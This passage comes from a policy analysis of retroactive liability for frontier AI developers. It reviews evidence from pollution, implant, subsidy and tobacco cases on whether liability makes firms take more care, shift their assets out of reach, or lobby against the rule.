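In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's pollution. Superfund makes the "operator" of a polluted site liable, but doesn't say when a parent counts as the operator of a factory that its subsidiary owns. The federal appeals courts, each covering a region called a circuit, had disagreed. In seven circuits, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some of them, if it merely had the power to control it. In the others, it was liable only if it had abused the subsidiary's separate legal status, for example to commit fraud.

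The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. A parent company was now liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget were not enough. The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in the seven circuits and changed much less in the rest of the country.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, treated this as a natural experiment. They followed factories owned by 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003 and compared the change in pollution in the seven circuits with the change elsewhere. They focused on toxic waste released into the ground, because that is what Superfund cleanups deal with. Where possible, they compared factories with the same parent in the same year, so that a parent's general financial troubles could not explain the difference.

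| Outcome | Change in the seven circuits after the ruling, relative to the rest |
|---|---|
| Ground pollution by subsidiaries | Up 5–9% |
| Ground pollution by subsidiaries of listed companies | Up about 17% |
| Ground pollution by factories with no parent company | No clear change |
| Air and water pollution by subsidiaries | No clear change |
| Changes to production processes to reduce pollution | Down 15–17% |
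| Output and employment | No clear change |
| Share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score | Up 23% |

The subsidiaries polluted more because they took fewer steps to prevent it, such as modifying equipment or improving chemical reactions. Their output hardly changed, so higher production does not explain the increase. The factories without a parent company help rule out an economic boom in those regions as the cause, since a boom should have made them pollute more too.

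The increase came from subsidiaries with poor credit records, which is strong evidence for deterrence, because a parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary can't pay for its own cleanup. Before the ruling, parents of financially weak subsidiaries could face a cleanup bill years later, which gave them a reason to pay for cleaner processes. When the Supreme Court removed most of that risk, they did less to make those processes cleaner.

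In the earlier example, a developer with $4 billion to lose would refuse the $50 million precaution even if the rule were certain and the payment immediate. By the same logic, if victims could also collect the remaining $6 billion from the developer's parent company, the parent would want the developer to take the precaution.

The response was stronger among parent companies that were close to financial distress or already had cleanup liabilities. These groups differed in other ways, so Akey and Appel advise caution about the comparison. Still, the result is consistent with the concern that a large bill for past conduct can make a company less willing to spend on future safety. A developer that is running out of cash may cut its safety budget for the same reason.

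The direction of the change is more certain than its exact size, because about 85% of the records show no ground pollution, which makes an average percentage change hard to interpret. Among factories that were polluting the ground before the ruling, the increase was similar, at 7.5–9.6%. The result also holds when Akey and Appel leave out any one circuit.

However, *Bestfoods* reduced liability, and firms might respond differently to an increase. A parent that faces a new liability could sell the subsidiary instead of making it cleaner. Among AI developers, the evidence is most relevant to xAI, because it is a subsidiary of SpaceX, and less relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic.

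Akey and Appel think output didn't change because preventing ground pollution is mostly a fixed cost. A factory pays for new equipment once, however much it then produces. Testing an AI model before release is similar, since the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Liability might therefore make a developer test more without reducing its sales.

### Limits on damages

Since the 1980s, many American states have passed tort reforms, which make it harder to win large sums in injury lawsuits. *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?* (Marchand, 2016) examined two of these reforms in 49 states between 1991 and 2012. Three years after a state capped punitive damages, toxic releases per factory were about 60% higher than they would otherwise have been. Three years after a state restricted joint and several liability, releases were about 15% lower.

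Deterrence theory predicts the first result, since a cap reduces what a careless polluter might have to pay. The second seems odd because this reform also protects defendants. Marchand argues that under joint and several liability, victims sue the richest company involved and ignore firms with little money. The rich company has no reason to bring the small firms into the case, because it must pay their shares anyway. Once each firm owes only its own share, the rich company gains by naming the others, so small firms have more to fear from a lawsuit.

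The AI LEAD Act mostly limits developers and deployers to their own shares of the harm. If Marchand is right, that limit could make small companies more careful. But small companies still can't pay more than they have, and any extra care would come mainly from wanting to avoid the cost and trouble of being sued.

The study is weak evidence. It is a master's student's essay, and it uses state totals, so it can't show which firms changed their behaviour. Regulators also added new industries to the pollution database in 1998, which could have raised the totals more in some states than in others. Releases were already about 18% higher two years before states capped punitive damages, so something else may have been raising pollution in those states. That difference is just statistically significant by the usual threshold, given the reported margin of error, though Marchand treats it as insignificant.

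A study of shareholder lawsuits has a similar problem. *Litigation pressure and pollution* covers S&P 500 companies from 1993 to 2020 and estimates that emissions were 48% higher after some states passed laws making it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. The effect is in the same direction as in the other studies, but its size is hard to believe. It is far larger than the effect Akey and Appel found, even though shareholder suits are a much less direct response to pollution than a cleanup bill. It was also smaller in high-emission industries, where the threat of a lawsuit over pollution should matter most.

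### Medical implants

Liability can also make a company give up a useful product, even when it did nothing wrong. In the 1980s Vitek, a small company, sold jaw implants that contained Teflon. Many broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost tens of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

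Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that patents for implants fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. Patents for the polymers themselves did not change significantly, so the suppliers' own research hardly suffered. Implants were a tiny part of the market for these materials, and the suppliers could stop selling to implant makers at little cost. Implant makers and patients bore most of the loss.

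Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers of raw materials and parts from most lawsuits over implants.

A frontier developer that sells its model to a maker of medical software could find itself in DuPont's position. It might earn very little from each patient, but if the software company went bankrupt, the developer would be the obvious one to sue. It could respond by testing the model more thoroughly for medical use, or by forbidding such use. Forbidding it is cheaper, but could deprive patients of a product that does more good than harm. Medicine is probably a more important market for AI developers than implants were for DuPont, though, so developers have more reason to stay.

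The fall in implant patents doesn't prove that the liability was excessive, because patents don't measure how safe an invention is or how much it helps patients. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), which covers medical device lawsuits more generally, is more favourable to liability and suggests that lawsuits led firms to develop safer devices. In a summary of that work, Galasso and Luo say that the damage to innovation was temporary and limited to the types of product involved in the lawsuits, and that patenting didn't decline.

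The two studies may differ because of who faced the lawsuits. A company that designs a device can make it safer and keep selling it. DuPont had little control over the design of a jaw implant, so the simplest way to avoid another lawsuit was to stop supplying the material. Developers that don't publish their weights have more control than DuPont did, because they can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how customers use it.

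### Subsidies cut after the fact

Several European governments have cut subsidies for renewable-energy plants that investors had already built. These cases show how investors react when a government changes the rules for past decisions, although the cuts did not impose liability, since nobody had to pay for harm.

Spain is the best-known case. In 2007 it promised solar plants decades of high prices for their electricity, and investors built far more plants than the government had planned. In December 2010 it limited the number of hours for which existing plants could claim the promised price. In 2013 it abolished the price guarantee and replaced it with payments meant to give each plant a "reasonable" return of about 7.4% a year before tax, taking into account what the plant had already earned. From 2011 the Czech Republic imposed a 26% levy on the revenue of recently built solar plants,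 and in 2014 Italy reduced payments to existing ones.

Investment in Spain then almost stopped. The country installed no new wind turbines in 2015, although it had been one of the world's leading markets. Foreign investors brought dozens of arbitration claims and won more than €1 billion.

The retroactive cuts only partly explain the fall in investment. Spain was in a deep recession, and in January 2012 it had also ended subsidies for new plants, which would have reduced investment even if the government had kept its earlier promises. A comparison of several countries is more informative. In *The Impact of Subsidy Retraction on European Renewable Energy Investments* (2022), Lars Sendstad and colleagues found that investment slowed after governments cut subsidies retroactively, and slowed more for solar power than for onshore wind.

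This supports Logue's argument that investors demand a better deal from a government that has broken its word. But the damage didn't last, and by 2019 Spain was the European Union's largest market for new solar plants. Equipment had become cheap enough that many projects no longer needed a subsidy, so investors had less reason to worry that the government would take it away.

A retroactive levy on all AI developers would resemble the Spanish cuts and might make investors more reluctant to fund new models. Section 501 of the AI LEAD Act would discourage investors less, because a developer whose systems had caused no harm would owe nothing. Developers also depend less on government promises than solar companies did in 2010.

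### Liability that firms only expect

The main gap in this evidence is that nearly all of it concerns rules already in force. The firms that Alberini and Austin studied knew which liability standard applied to them, and subsidiaries polluted more after the Supreme Court had decided *Bestfoods*. The Spanish case shows how investors behave after a government has acted retroactively. None of these studies measures whether firms took more care because they thought legislators might later hold them liable for what they were doing. Todd Gormley and David Matsa studied firms that faced a new risk of future lawsuits, but they looked at what the firms bought and how they used their cash.

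The ideal test would check whether manufacturers that foresaw Superfund in the 1970s handled their waste more carefully than similar ones that didn't. Researchers can rarely observe what firms expected, so the available evidence is indirect.

Akey and Appel found that investors seemed to anticipate the Supreme Court's ruling in *Bestfoods*. The Court heard the case in March 1998 and ruled in June. In the days after the hearing, shares in parent companies with many factories in the seven circuits rose by about 0.8% to 1.5% relative to those of other parents. They didn't move noticeably after the ruling, apparently because investors had already guessed the result from the justices' questions. The rise was not clear in the first day after the hearing, though, so other news may have contributed. It also shows only that investors respond to expected liability. Pollution figures are annual, which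 is too coarse to show whether factories also responded in the three months between the hearing and the ruling.

*The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to this question. It looks at companies that had not been sued themselves, after a leading rival was sued over pollution. The law had not changed, but these companies had reason to think they might be sued next.

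Chen and colleagues began with more than 1,000 federal environmental lawsuits filed between 2003 and 2020. They kept the cases in which the defendant was one of the five largest companies in its industry and its shares fell at least 5% relative to companies of similar size around the filing. This left 55 lawsuits with usable data and 146 rivals in the same narrow industries. The researchers compared these rivals with companies in related industries over the three years before and after each lawsuit.

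The rivals cut their toxic releases by about 13% or 14% (the draft gives both figures) and their releases of cancer-causing chemicals by 16.5%. They also published more information about their pollution. Their return on assets, a measure of profitability, fell by 1.5 percentage points, with the fall concentrated among those that cut releases most. An updated version summarised in 2026 covers 87 lawsuits and puts the reduction at 16.9%. In that version, the response was strongest among heavy polluters and after lawsuits that alleged harm to human health.

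Law (2024), who discussed the draft at a conference, pointed out that lawsuits don't happen at random and that the comparison companies may have been too different from the rivals. Law also worried that some of the rivals were being sued themselves, although according to the draft, the study excludes companies with their own environmental lawsuits in the period.

The way Chen and colleagues selected the lawsuits could also have biased their results. When a leading company's shares fall by 5%, its whole industry may be in trouble, and an industry in trouble produces less and pollutes less regardless of any lawsuit. The fall in profits makes this more plausible. The average company in the sample earned 3.6% on its assets, so a drop of 1.5 percentage points is about two fifths of its profit, which seems a lot to spend on a 14% cut in toxic releases. But the rivals' carbon emissions rose, which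 would be strange if they were simply producing less. The lawsuits therefore probably reduced toxic releases, but perhaps by less than the estimates suggest.

The rivals' carbon emissions may have risen because of how they cut the pollution that could get them sued. None of the lawsuits whose complaints Chen and colleagues could read concerned carbon. Robinson, Skinner and Wang found a similarly narrow response to lawsuits over what companies had said about the environment. Other companies in the industry changed what they disclosed but showed no sign of changing their environmental practices. If AI developers mainly fear lawsuits over hacking, they may improve their protection against hacking and neglect other risks. If they fear lawsuits over misleading safety claims, they may just make fewer claims.

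The lawsuit study does support one important step in the argument for retroactive liability. Companies appear to spend money on prevention when they think they are more likely to owe damages, even if nobody has sued them and the law hasn't changed. A developer's expected damages rise when Congress becomes more likely to adopt a liability rule, just as they do when a victim becomes more likely to win under an existing one.

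Section 501 is probably a weaker threat, though, because Congress has not passed it and no developer has been sued under it. The rivals had just watched a court case begin against a similar company under a law they knew. Negative news reports about their own pollution also increased, so they may have been protecting their reputations as well as avoiding lawsuits.

Where *Bestfoods* protected parent companies from liability, pollution rose by 5–9%. If firms respond in proportion to the chance of having to pay, a 25% chance of an equally important rule would change pollution by only 1% or 2%, roughly. The effect on AI developers would probably be larger, because *Bestfoods* mattered only when a subsidiary couldn't pay its own bill, whereas section 501 would apply to solvent developers too. The lawsuit study suggests that the response could grow considerably once a court case against one leading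 developer makes the others think they could be next.

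## Do firms move assets and risky work out of reach?

A company that expects to owe damages can take more care, or it can leave less for victims to collect. In the earlier example, a developer could spend $50 million to cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. Suppose it could pay the full $10 billion, but before the release it moves the model into a subsidiary with $1 billion of assets. If the courts respect limited liability, the most it can lose is $1 billion. Without the precaution, its expected damages fall from $200 million to $20 million. The $50 million precaution was worth $100 million to the company before the move and is worth $10 million afterwards.

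Those figures assume that the rule is certain, proof is easy and payment is immediate. Under the example's base assumptions, the move would still save the company about $45 million, compared with $25 million for the precaution. If the reorganisation cost a few million dollars in legal fees, the company could respond to the threat of liability by creating a new subsidiary and doing no extra testing.

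A subsidiary protects its parent only from liability for harm that the subsidiary causes, so a company has to set one up before doing the risky work. The company stays liable for work it has already done itself. A developer that fears a retroactive law must therefore either reorganise before it knows what the law will say or separate its assets from a liability it already has.

### Thin subsidiaries

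Shipowners have long used thin subsidiaries, which have too little money to pay for the harm they might cause. An owner puts each tanker in a separate company, so that claims over one ship's spill can't reach the rest of the fleet. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, according to van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon's *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (1997). Congress sharply raised liability for oil spills in 1990, and some owners prepared to divide their fleets. That law was only about a year old in 1991, so it probably explains only part of the rise.

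American courts make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary caused ("piercing the corporate veil") only in exceptional cases, such as when the parent used the subsidiary for fraud or didn't really run it as a separate company. If the subsidiary belongs to another subsidiary, a claimant has to trace the parent's decisions through both, and large groups often have several layers of subsidiaries. In 2013, for example, Dow Chemical had 33 American subsidiaries in five layers.

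Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, tested whether chemical companies keep their most polluting work in corporate layers further from the parent company. They counted the layers between the parent and each of 7,400 workplaces in the 67 largest American chemical groups, and found that polluting sites tended to be further down. They also followed 1,186 polluting plants from 2010 to 2019, weighting emissions by toxicity. One extra layer was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to a summary by the Strategic Management Society, whose journal published the study.

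When the parent was headquartered in a state with weak environmental enforcement, polluting sites were about as likely to belong to the parent itself as to a distant subsidiary. When the state was strict, they were more likely to belong to subsidiaries in the lower layers. This would make sense if parents use subsidiaries as protection, since a parent in a strict state faces a greater risk from enforcement.

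The study still doesn't show that adding a layer causes more pollution. A group may buy a polluting business that already has its own subsidiaries and leave them as they are. Many American companies also reorganised their divisions as subsidiaries after a tax change in 1986. Managers at headquarters may also pay less attention to a distant plant. Akey and Appel provide stronger evidence of causation, because pollution rose by 5–9% after the Supreme Court changed parent companies' legal protection.

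### Leaving the work to small firms

A company can also pay another firm to do the dangerous work. In 1973 Allied Chemical hired Life Sciences Products, a small firm run by two of Allied's former employees, to make the pesticide Kepone. Alberini and Austin describe how Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant and emissions from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences Products $3.8 million, but the firm was worth only $32 and never paid. A court still fined Allied $13.2 million in 1976, because Allied had also discharged Kepone into the James River itself.

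*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examined whether other companies were also handing risky work to small firms. It focused on diseases such as cancer, which may appear decades after a worker inhales a chemical. By then a small firm may have closed, leaving nobody to sue. Changes in American law in the early 1970s had made such claims a greater risk to employers, which gave large companies a reason to hand over the riskiest stages of production.

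To test this, Ringleb and Wiggins compared how many small firms entered different American industries between 1967 and 1980. They measured an industry's hazard by how often its workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens. Small firms entered the more hazardous industries at a much higher rate. Later writers usually quote the estimate that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20%.

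That is a very large effect, and the evidence is indirect, since Ringleb and Wiggins observed new firms, not large companies' decisions to give up work. Congress also passed a major workplace safety law in 1970, which may have changed the same industries for other reasons.

*Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) showed that higher liability can attract new firms even if every firm can pay its damages in full. Suppose an accident does harm of 100 plus the square of the firm's output. Harm per unit is lowest when the firm makes 10 units. If a change in the law makes firms pay four times as much for the part that grows with output, the cheapest size falls to 5 units. Competition pushes firms towards that size, so making the same total takes twice as many firms. The actual increase would be smaller, because prices rise and customers buy less. In Hamilton's model the firms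 also make safer products, so the arrival of small firms is not by itself proof that anybody is avoiding liability.

Small firms might also enter without any large company handing over work. A firm that would go bankrupt after an accident doesn't need to charge its customers for the full risk, so it can undercut a rival that would have to pay. van ’t Veld and colleagues add this to Ringleb and Wiggins's explanation. They also cite a later study by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb that found more direct evidence of large companies giving up stages of production. The result is equally bad for victims either way, but a rule aimed at companies that reorganise would not cover the newcomers.

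Alberini and Austin found no clear growth in small firms when states made polluters strictly liable, perhaps because chemical spills are usually obvious at once. A contractor then has little time to disappear before the claims arrive. Many AI accidents would also be obvious at once, so short-lived contractors would be less useful to a developer than they were to companies handling carcinogens, which can take years to cause illness.

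Large developers may also have an advantage in preventing accidents. In the model of van ’t Veld and colleagues, liability favours large firms if, with the same safety spending per unit, doubling a firm's size at least halves its accident rate per unit sold. A frontier developer can spread the cost of testing a model over hundreds of millions of users. But one undetected flaw reaches all those users, so it is unclear whether AI meets this condition.

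### Shifting risk by contract

After the 1990 oil spill law, some refiners reacted by no longer taking ownership of oil in the seller's port, as they usually had, and waiting until it reached their plants. Van ’t Veld and colleagues, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, report that a Texas trader offered to own the oil during the voyage for at least 10 cents a barrel. On a cargo of a million barrels, that is at least $100,000 for taking on a risk that could run to billions. A trader with few assets can charge so little because he would go bankrupt before paying for a large spill.

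More often, one company signs an indemnity, a promise to reimburse another for its losses. The victim can still sue the company that received the promise, which bears the loss if the other can't pay. Superfund explicitly lets polluters arrange reimbursement among themselves but keeps each of them liable to the government.

An indemnity can cover liability under a law passed after the contract was signed. In *Olin Corp. v. Consolidated Aluminum Corp.* (1993), a federal appeals court required one company to cover another's Superfund costs under contracts signed in the 1970s, before the Superfund law existed, because their wording was broad enough to include future liabilities. A developer can therefore prepare for a retroactive statute by having its customers sign a similarly broad promise to cover its liabilities.

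### Chemours and Johnson & Johnson

In July 2015 DuPont turned its Teflon business into a separate company, Chemours, and gave the shares to its shareholders. Chemours took over most of DuPont's environmental liabilities, including those for PFOA, and promised to reimburse DuPont for them without limit. It also borrowed about $4 billion and paid nearly all of it to DuPont.

DuPont stayed liable to the people it had harmed, so the arrangement protected it only as long as Chemours could pay. The two companies each paid half of the 2017 settlement of $670 million. Chemours sued in 2019, complaining that before the split DuPont had put the maximum cost of the residents' injury claims at $128 million. A Delaware judge dismissed the case because the separation contract, made while DuPont still controlled Chemours, required private arbitration. In 2021 Chemours agreed to pay half of up to $4 billion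 in future costs from PFOA and related chemicals, and DuPont and its successor Corteva agreed to pay the other half.

State governments attacked the split as a fraudulent transfer. *Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) explains that fraudulent transfer law stops a debtor from moving assets out of its creditors' reach shortly before bankruptcy. In 2022 North Carolina's Supreme Court let the state pursue DuPont's successors over the old company's pollution. New Jersey, which had also challenged the transfer, settled with the three companies in 2025 for $875 million over 25 years, plus a reserve fund in case they failed to pay for the cleanup. The split moved much of the cost to Chemours but didn't put DuPont's money out of reach.

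Johnson & Johnson tried to settle its talc liabilities in bankruptcy without going bankrupt itself. By 2021 it faced about 38,000 claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. That October it used a Texas law that lets a company divide in two and choose how to split its assets and debts. It assigned the talc claims to a new subsidiary, LTL Management, which froze the lawsuits by filing for bankruptcy two days later.

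The group had promised LTL funding of up to about $61.5 billion. Without that promise, claimants could have challenged the division as a fraudulent transfer. But in January 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy because, with that funding, LTL was not in financial distress. LTL filed again in April with weaker funding, and a judge dismissed that case in July. A third attempt, through another subsidiary, failed in March 2025, partly because the judge found serious faults in the vote among claimants.

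The first two bankruptcies still delayed most of the lawsuits against Johnson & Johnson for much of two years. At a discount rate of 10%, a two-year delay cuts the present value of damages by about 17%. Other courts have been more lenient. Georgia-Pacific used the same method for its asbestos claims in 2017, and the bankruptcy was still blocking those lawsuits eight years later.

### Paying out cash or buying other businesses

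Paying dividends can also reduce what victims could collect from a company. If the developer with $4 billion to lose paid $3 billion to its shareholders, it would have as little at stake as the parent of the $1 billion subsidiary. This weakens Randolph Beard's argument that a company close to bankruptcy may spend too much on precautions. Beard assumed the company keeps its spare cash, but van 't Veld and colleagues point out that its shareholders would do better to take the cash out at once.

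Creditors can sometimes recover such a dividend as a fraudulent transfer, but usually only if they act within about four years. They must also show that the company meant to cheat them, or that the dividend left it unable to meet its obligations. In 2026 a court would find it hard to count as an obligation a bill that Congress might never pass. By the time a retroactive statute led to a judgment in 2031, it would usually be too late to recover the dividend.

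*Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2011) provides some of the best evidence on what companies do when they learn that they may have to pay for past conduct. The US government periodically adds chemicals to an official list of known and suspected carcinogens. Companies whose workers have already handled a newly listed chemical face a greater risk of claims, although the workers may not fall ill for years. The companies can't undo the exposure, and the listing barely affects their current income.

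Gormley and Matsa studied 2,209 companies in industries affected by such listings between 1983 and 2004. They identified these industries from a government survey of 4,490 workplaces in the early 1980s, which recorded the chemicals workers were handling. They compared the companies with 8,373 others in similar industries over the ten years before and after each listing. The figures below are from the study's 2010 draft.

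| Outcome after the listing | Affected companies compared with others |
|---|---|
| Total assets | Up 10% |
| Total assets of companies closest to bankruptcy | Up 38% |
| Total assets of companies furthest from bankruptcy | No clear change |
| Number of acquisitions in affected industries | Up 6.6% |
| Size of the companies they bought | 39% larger |
| Premium paid over the target's market value | 14 percentage points higher |
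| Share-price reaction to the acquisitions | 1.3 percentage points lower |

The companies, especially the financially weak ones, grew by buying large businesses with plenty of cash, often in unrelated industries, and paid mostly with shares. The growth began in the year of the chemical's listing, with no sign of it beforehand, and was larger where more workers had handled the chemical. Both patterns make liability a more likely cause than a general boom in those industries.

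Buying an unrelated business exposes assets rather than shielding them, because victims can claim against the buyer's new wealth as well as its old. A lawyer told Gormley and Matsa that when a driver facing a lawsuit wins the lottery, the victim benefits. The purchases weren't safety measures either, since they did nothing for workers who had already handled the chemical. Some of the growth could have come from protective equipment, but most of it probably didn't, because sales rose about as much as assets. The companies may also have made their workplaces safer, but the study didn't measure this.

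The growth seems to have served managers more than shareholders. Companies with weak shareholder rights grew by about 34%, and growth was also strong where managers owned a large stake. Among affected companies, those that grew fastest were less likely to replace their chief executive or disappear from the stock market. Companies where shareholders had more power didn't grow, but increased dividends and share buybacks. Those payouts leave less money for victims, although shareholders may simply have preferred to invest it elsewhere.

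These companies were in a situation close to expected retroactive liability, because they learned that they might have to pay for something they could no longer change. However, the duty to compensate workers already existed, and what they learned about was the danger. A frontier developer that expects a clause like section 501 would face a similar problem with its old models. If it reacted as these companies did, it would raise money from investors and diversify, and victims would be more likely to get paid, but the models it was still developing might be no safer.

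Diversification doesn't guarantee that a firm's assets will stay within reach of plaintiffs. Gormley and Matsa note that tobacco companies bought food businesses as the evidence against smoking grew. R.J. Reynolds bought Nabisco in 1985, but the combined company separated its tobacco and food businesses in 1999, when smoking lawsuits were threatening both.

### How frontier developers are organised

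A company's structure can limit its liability even if nobody chose the structure for that purpose. Evidence of intent would include a reorganisation soon after a new legal threat, a subsidiary with far less money than its work requires, or internal documents that give liability as the reason. No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its riskiest models into an underfunded subsidiary to avoid damages.

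The need to attract investors is a more obvious explanation for OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation than fear of liability. The company turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation that owns about 26% of the shares. OpenAI wanted a more conventional structure for investors, and SoftBank had made part of its investment depend on the change. OpenAI had also announced the plan in December 2024, nine months before senators introduced the AI LEAD Act. If the corporation went bankrupt, the foundation would normally lose only its stake, but that stake is almost all of its wealth, so the structure protects little else.

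Google did the opposite in 2023, when it merged its own AI laboratory with DeepMind, a London subsidiary that had previously asked for more legal independence. If Google's main aim had been to protect its advertising business from liability, it would have kept the two apart. SpaceX could benefit from limited liability if it keeps xAI as a subsidiary, but that is also a normal way to own an acquired company.

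Using a subsidiary with few assets to limit liability would be harder for a frontier model than for an oil tanker. If a small company ran the agents while a richer one kept the weights and the researchers, victims could still sue the richer company as the developer because it trained the model. OpenAI and Anthropic also have less reason to do this, since they have no large separate business to protect.

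Leaving risky products to smaller firms may be easier. Two Google researchers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which sells chatbots that play characters. In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired the founders. After a teenager's suicide, his mother sued both companies. Google argued that it had not designed or managed the product, but in May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims against it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The case shows that leaving a product to a separate company may not protect a wealthy partner from being sued over it, though it doesn't show that Google arranged matters this way to avoid liability.

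Developers increasingly rent data centres that belong to separate companies. In October 2025 Meta put its $27 billion Hyperion project in Louisiana into a joint venture, 80% owned by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl, and it rents the site back. xAI arranged for a separate company to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to it. Developers make these deals mainly to raise money without adding as much debt to their own accounts.

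Victims can't seize a data centre that the developer doesn't own, but they may lose less from this than it seems. If a developer borrowed $10 billion to build one, the lender would normally have first claim on the building, ahead of victims. A developer that rents has neither the building nor the loan. A long lease that the developer can't cancel is a larger danger to victims, because the landlord would be another creditor if the developer went bankrupt, as Anthropic's computing suppliers would be if Anthropic did.

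Contract terms matter more directly. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. They also required business users to reimburse OpenAI for third-party claims arising from their use of the service. A hospital that had never signed these terms could still sue OpenAI if an agent used by a business customer shut down the hospital's computers. OpenAI could then try to recover the money from that customer, but a start-up with ten employees could not cover a $500 million claim.

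Large customers can cover more of the damages, which weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions. If customers would reimburse 60% of the damages in the earlier example, the $50 million precaution would be worth about $10 million to the developer instead of $25 million. The customers would have a reason to demand safer models, but they know less than the developer about what its models can do.

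Some promises increase a firm's liability, such as Anthropic's uncapped indemnities. In late 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, because customers were afraid to use the models without that protection.

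## Do firms lobby against liability instead of reducing risk?

A developer can also try to stop Congress from passing the rule. In the earlier example, the developer sees a 50% chance of a retroactive rule and expects to pay about $50 million in damages (0.02 × $10 billion × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.62). The $50 million precaution would halve the expected damages, saving about $25 million, for a net loss of about $25 million. A $10 million lobbying campaign that cut the chance of adoption from 50% to 25% would save the same amount, for a net gain of about $15 million.

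The campaign also makes the precaution less valuable, because once the chance of adoption is 25%, the precaution saves the developer only about $12 million. This matters most for cheap precautions that the developer would otherwise have bought. If the same tests and safeguards cost $20 million, for example, they would be worth buying without the campaign but not with it.

| What the developer does | Spending | Expected damages | Total cost |
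|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Takes the precaution | $20 million | $25 million | $45 million |
| Lobbies | $10 million | $25 million | $35 million |
| Does both | $30 million | $12 million | $42 million |

Lobbying alone costs the developer least, but it prevents none of the $100 million in expected harm that the precaution would have prevented. Nobody can know in advance how much a campaign will change the chance of adoption, but this one would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by only about ten percentage points.

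Retroactive liability makes lobbying even more attractive. Suppose the developer also expects to pay $40 million in liability for models it released years ago. Precautions on its next model can't reduce that amount, but the lobbying campaign would halve it, saving another $20 million.

### Who pays for the campaign?

If one developer defeats a liability bill, its rivals benefit without paying. Suppose five developers would each save $25 million, but the campaign costs $60 million. None of them would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the others paid. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with large stakes overcome this problem more easily than large groups with small ones. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier labs. That is few enough to share the campaign's cost, which in this example would be $12 million each.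 Future victims of AI accidents can't organise this way because they don't yet know who they are.

Other groups can lobby for liability. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for strict liability. Under the bill, a company that released an AI model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the model. The bill would also cancel contracts that force customers to reimburse a frontier developer.

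Safety work can serve as lobbying, because lawmakers have less reason to impose harsh rules on an industry that seems careful. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in 2000 that American factories cut toxic releases faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they interpreted as an attempt to head off regulation. If the precaution in the example also lowered the chance of adoption from 50% to 40%, it would be worth about $30 million instead of $25 million. But this extra incentive favours safety work that lawmakers can see. It is also unreliable, since an accident at a careless rival could lead Congress to act anyway.

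### Superfund, guns and oil

In the 1990s insurers and manufacturers campaigned to end Superfund's retroactive liability. Insurers had a strong interest because manufacturers wanted them to pay for old waste under old policies. They also had a good argument, since a 1992 RAND study found that 88% of what insurers spent on Superfund claims went to legal fees and other transaction costs. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, Representative Michael Oxley and Senator Bob Smith led efforts to repeal liability for old waste or to refund part of its cost.

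Congress passed neither a repeal nor a general refund. Somebody else would have had to pay for the cleanup, and the Clinton administration attacked the idea as a gift to polluters. The campaign's supporters got smaller concessions. Congress protected lenders in 1996, scrap recyclers in 1999 and companies that had sent only tiny amounts of waste in 2002. It also let the taxes that financed the fund expire at the end of 1995 and didn't revive any of them until 2021.

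From 1998, more than thirty American cities and counties sued gun makers over the cost of gun violence. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration to fit locks to its guns and control its dealers more tightly, in return for an end to some of the lawsuits. Gun owners boycotted the company. The next year its British parent, which had paid $112.5 million for it in 1987, sold it for $15 million. No other large manufacturer signed the agreement.

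The rest of the industry relied on Congress, where the National Rifle Association lobbied for immunity. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 barred most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns and required courts to dismiss those already pending, with some exceptions, including one for defective products. The threat of liability had led one company to make a real safety commitment, but its competitors got protection without making one.

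Oil companies have used the courts and Congress against climate superfund laws. The American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce sued Vermont in December 2024, more than two years before the state expects to bill anyone. In June 2025, sixteen Republican attorneys general asked the Justice Department to consider a liability shield like the one gun makers have. In early 2026, the institute made stopping climate lawsuits and superfund laws one of its priorities, and Representative Harriet Hageman of Wyoming said she was working on a bill.

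Congress had not passed a liability shield by the time the Supreme Court heard the Boulder case in October, so the companies' main successes have been the court rulings against New York. Their response fits the theory well, because cutting emissions now wouldn't reduce an oil company's bill under either state law, so it can only fight the law.

### Liability in AI bills

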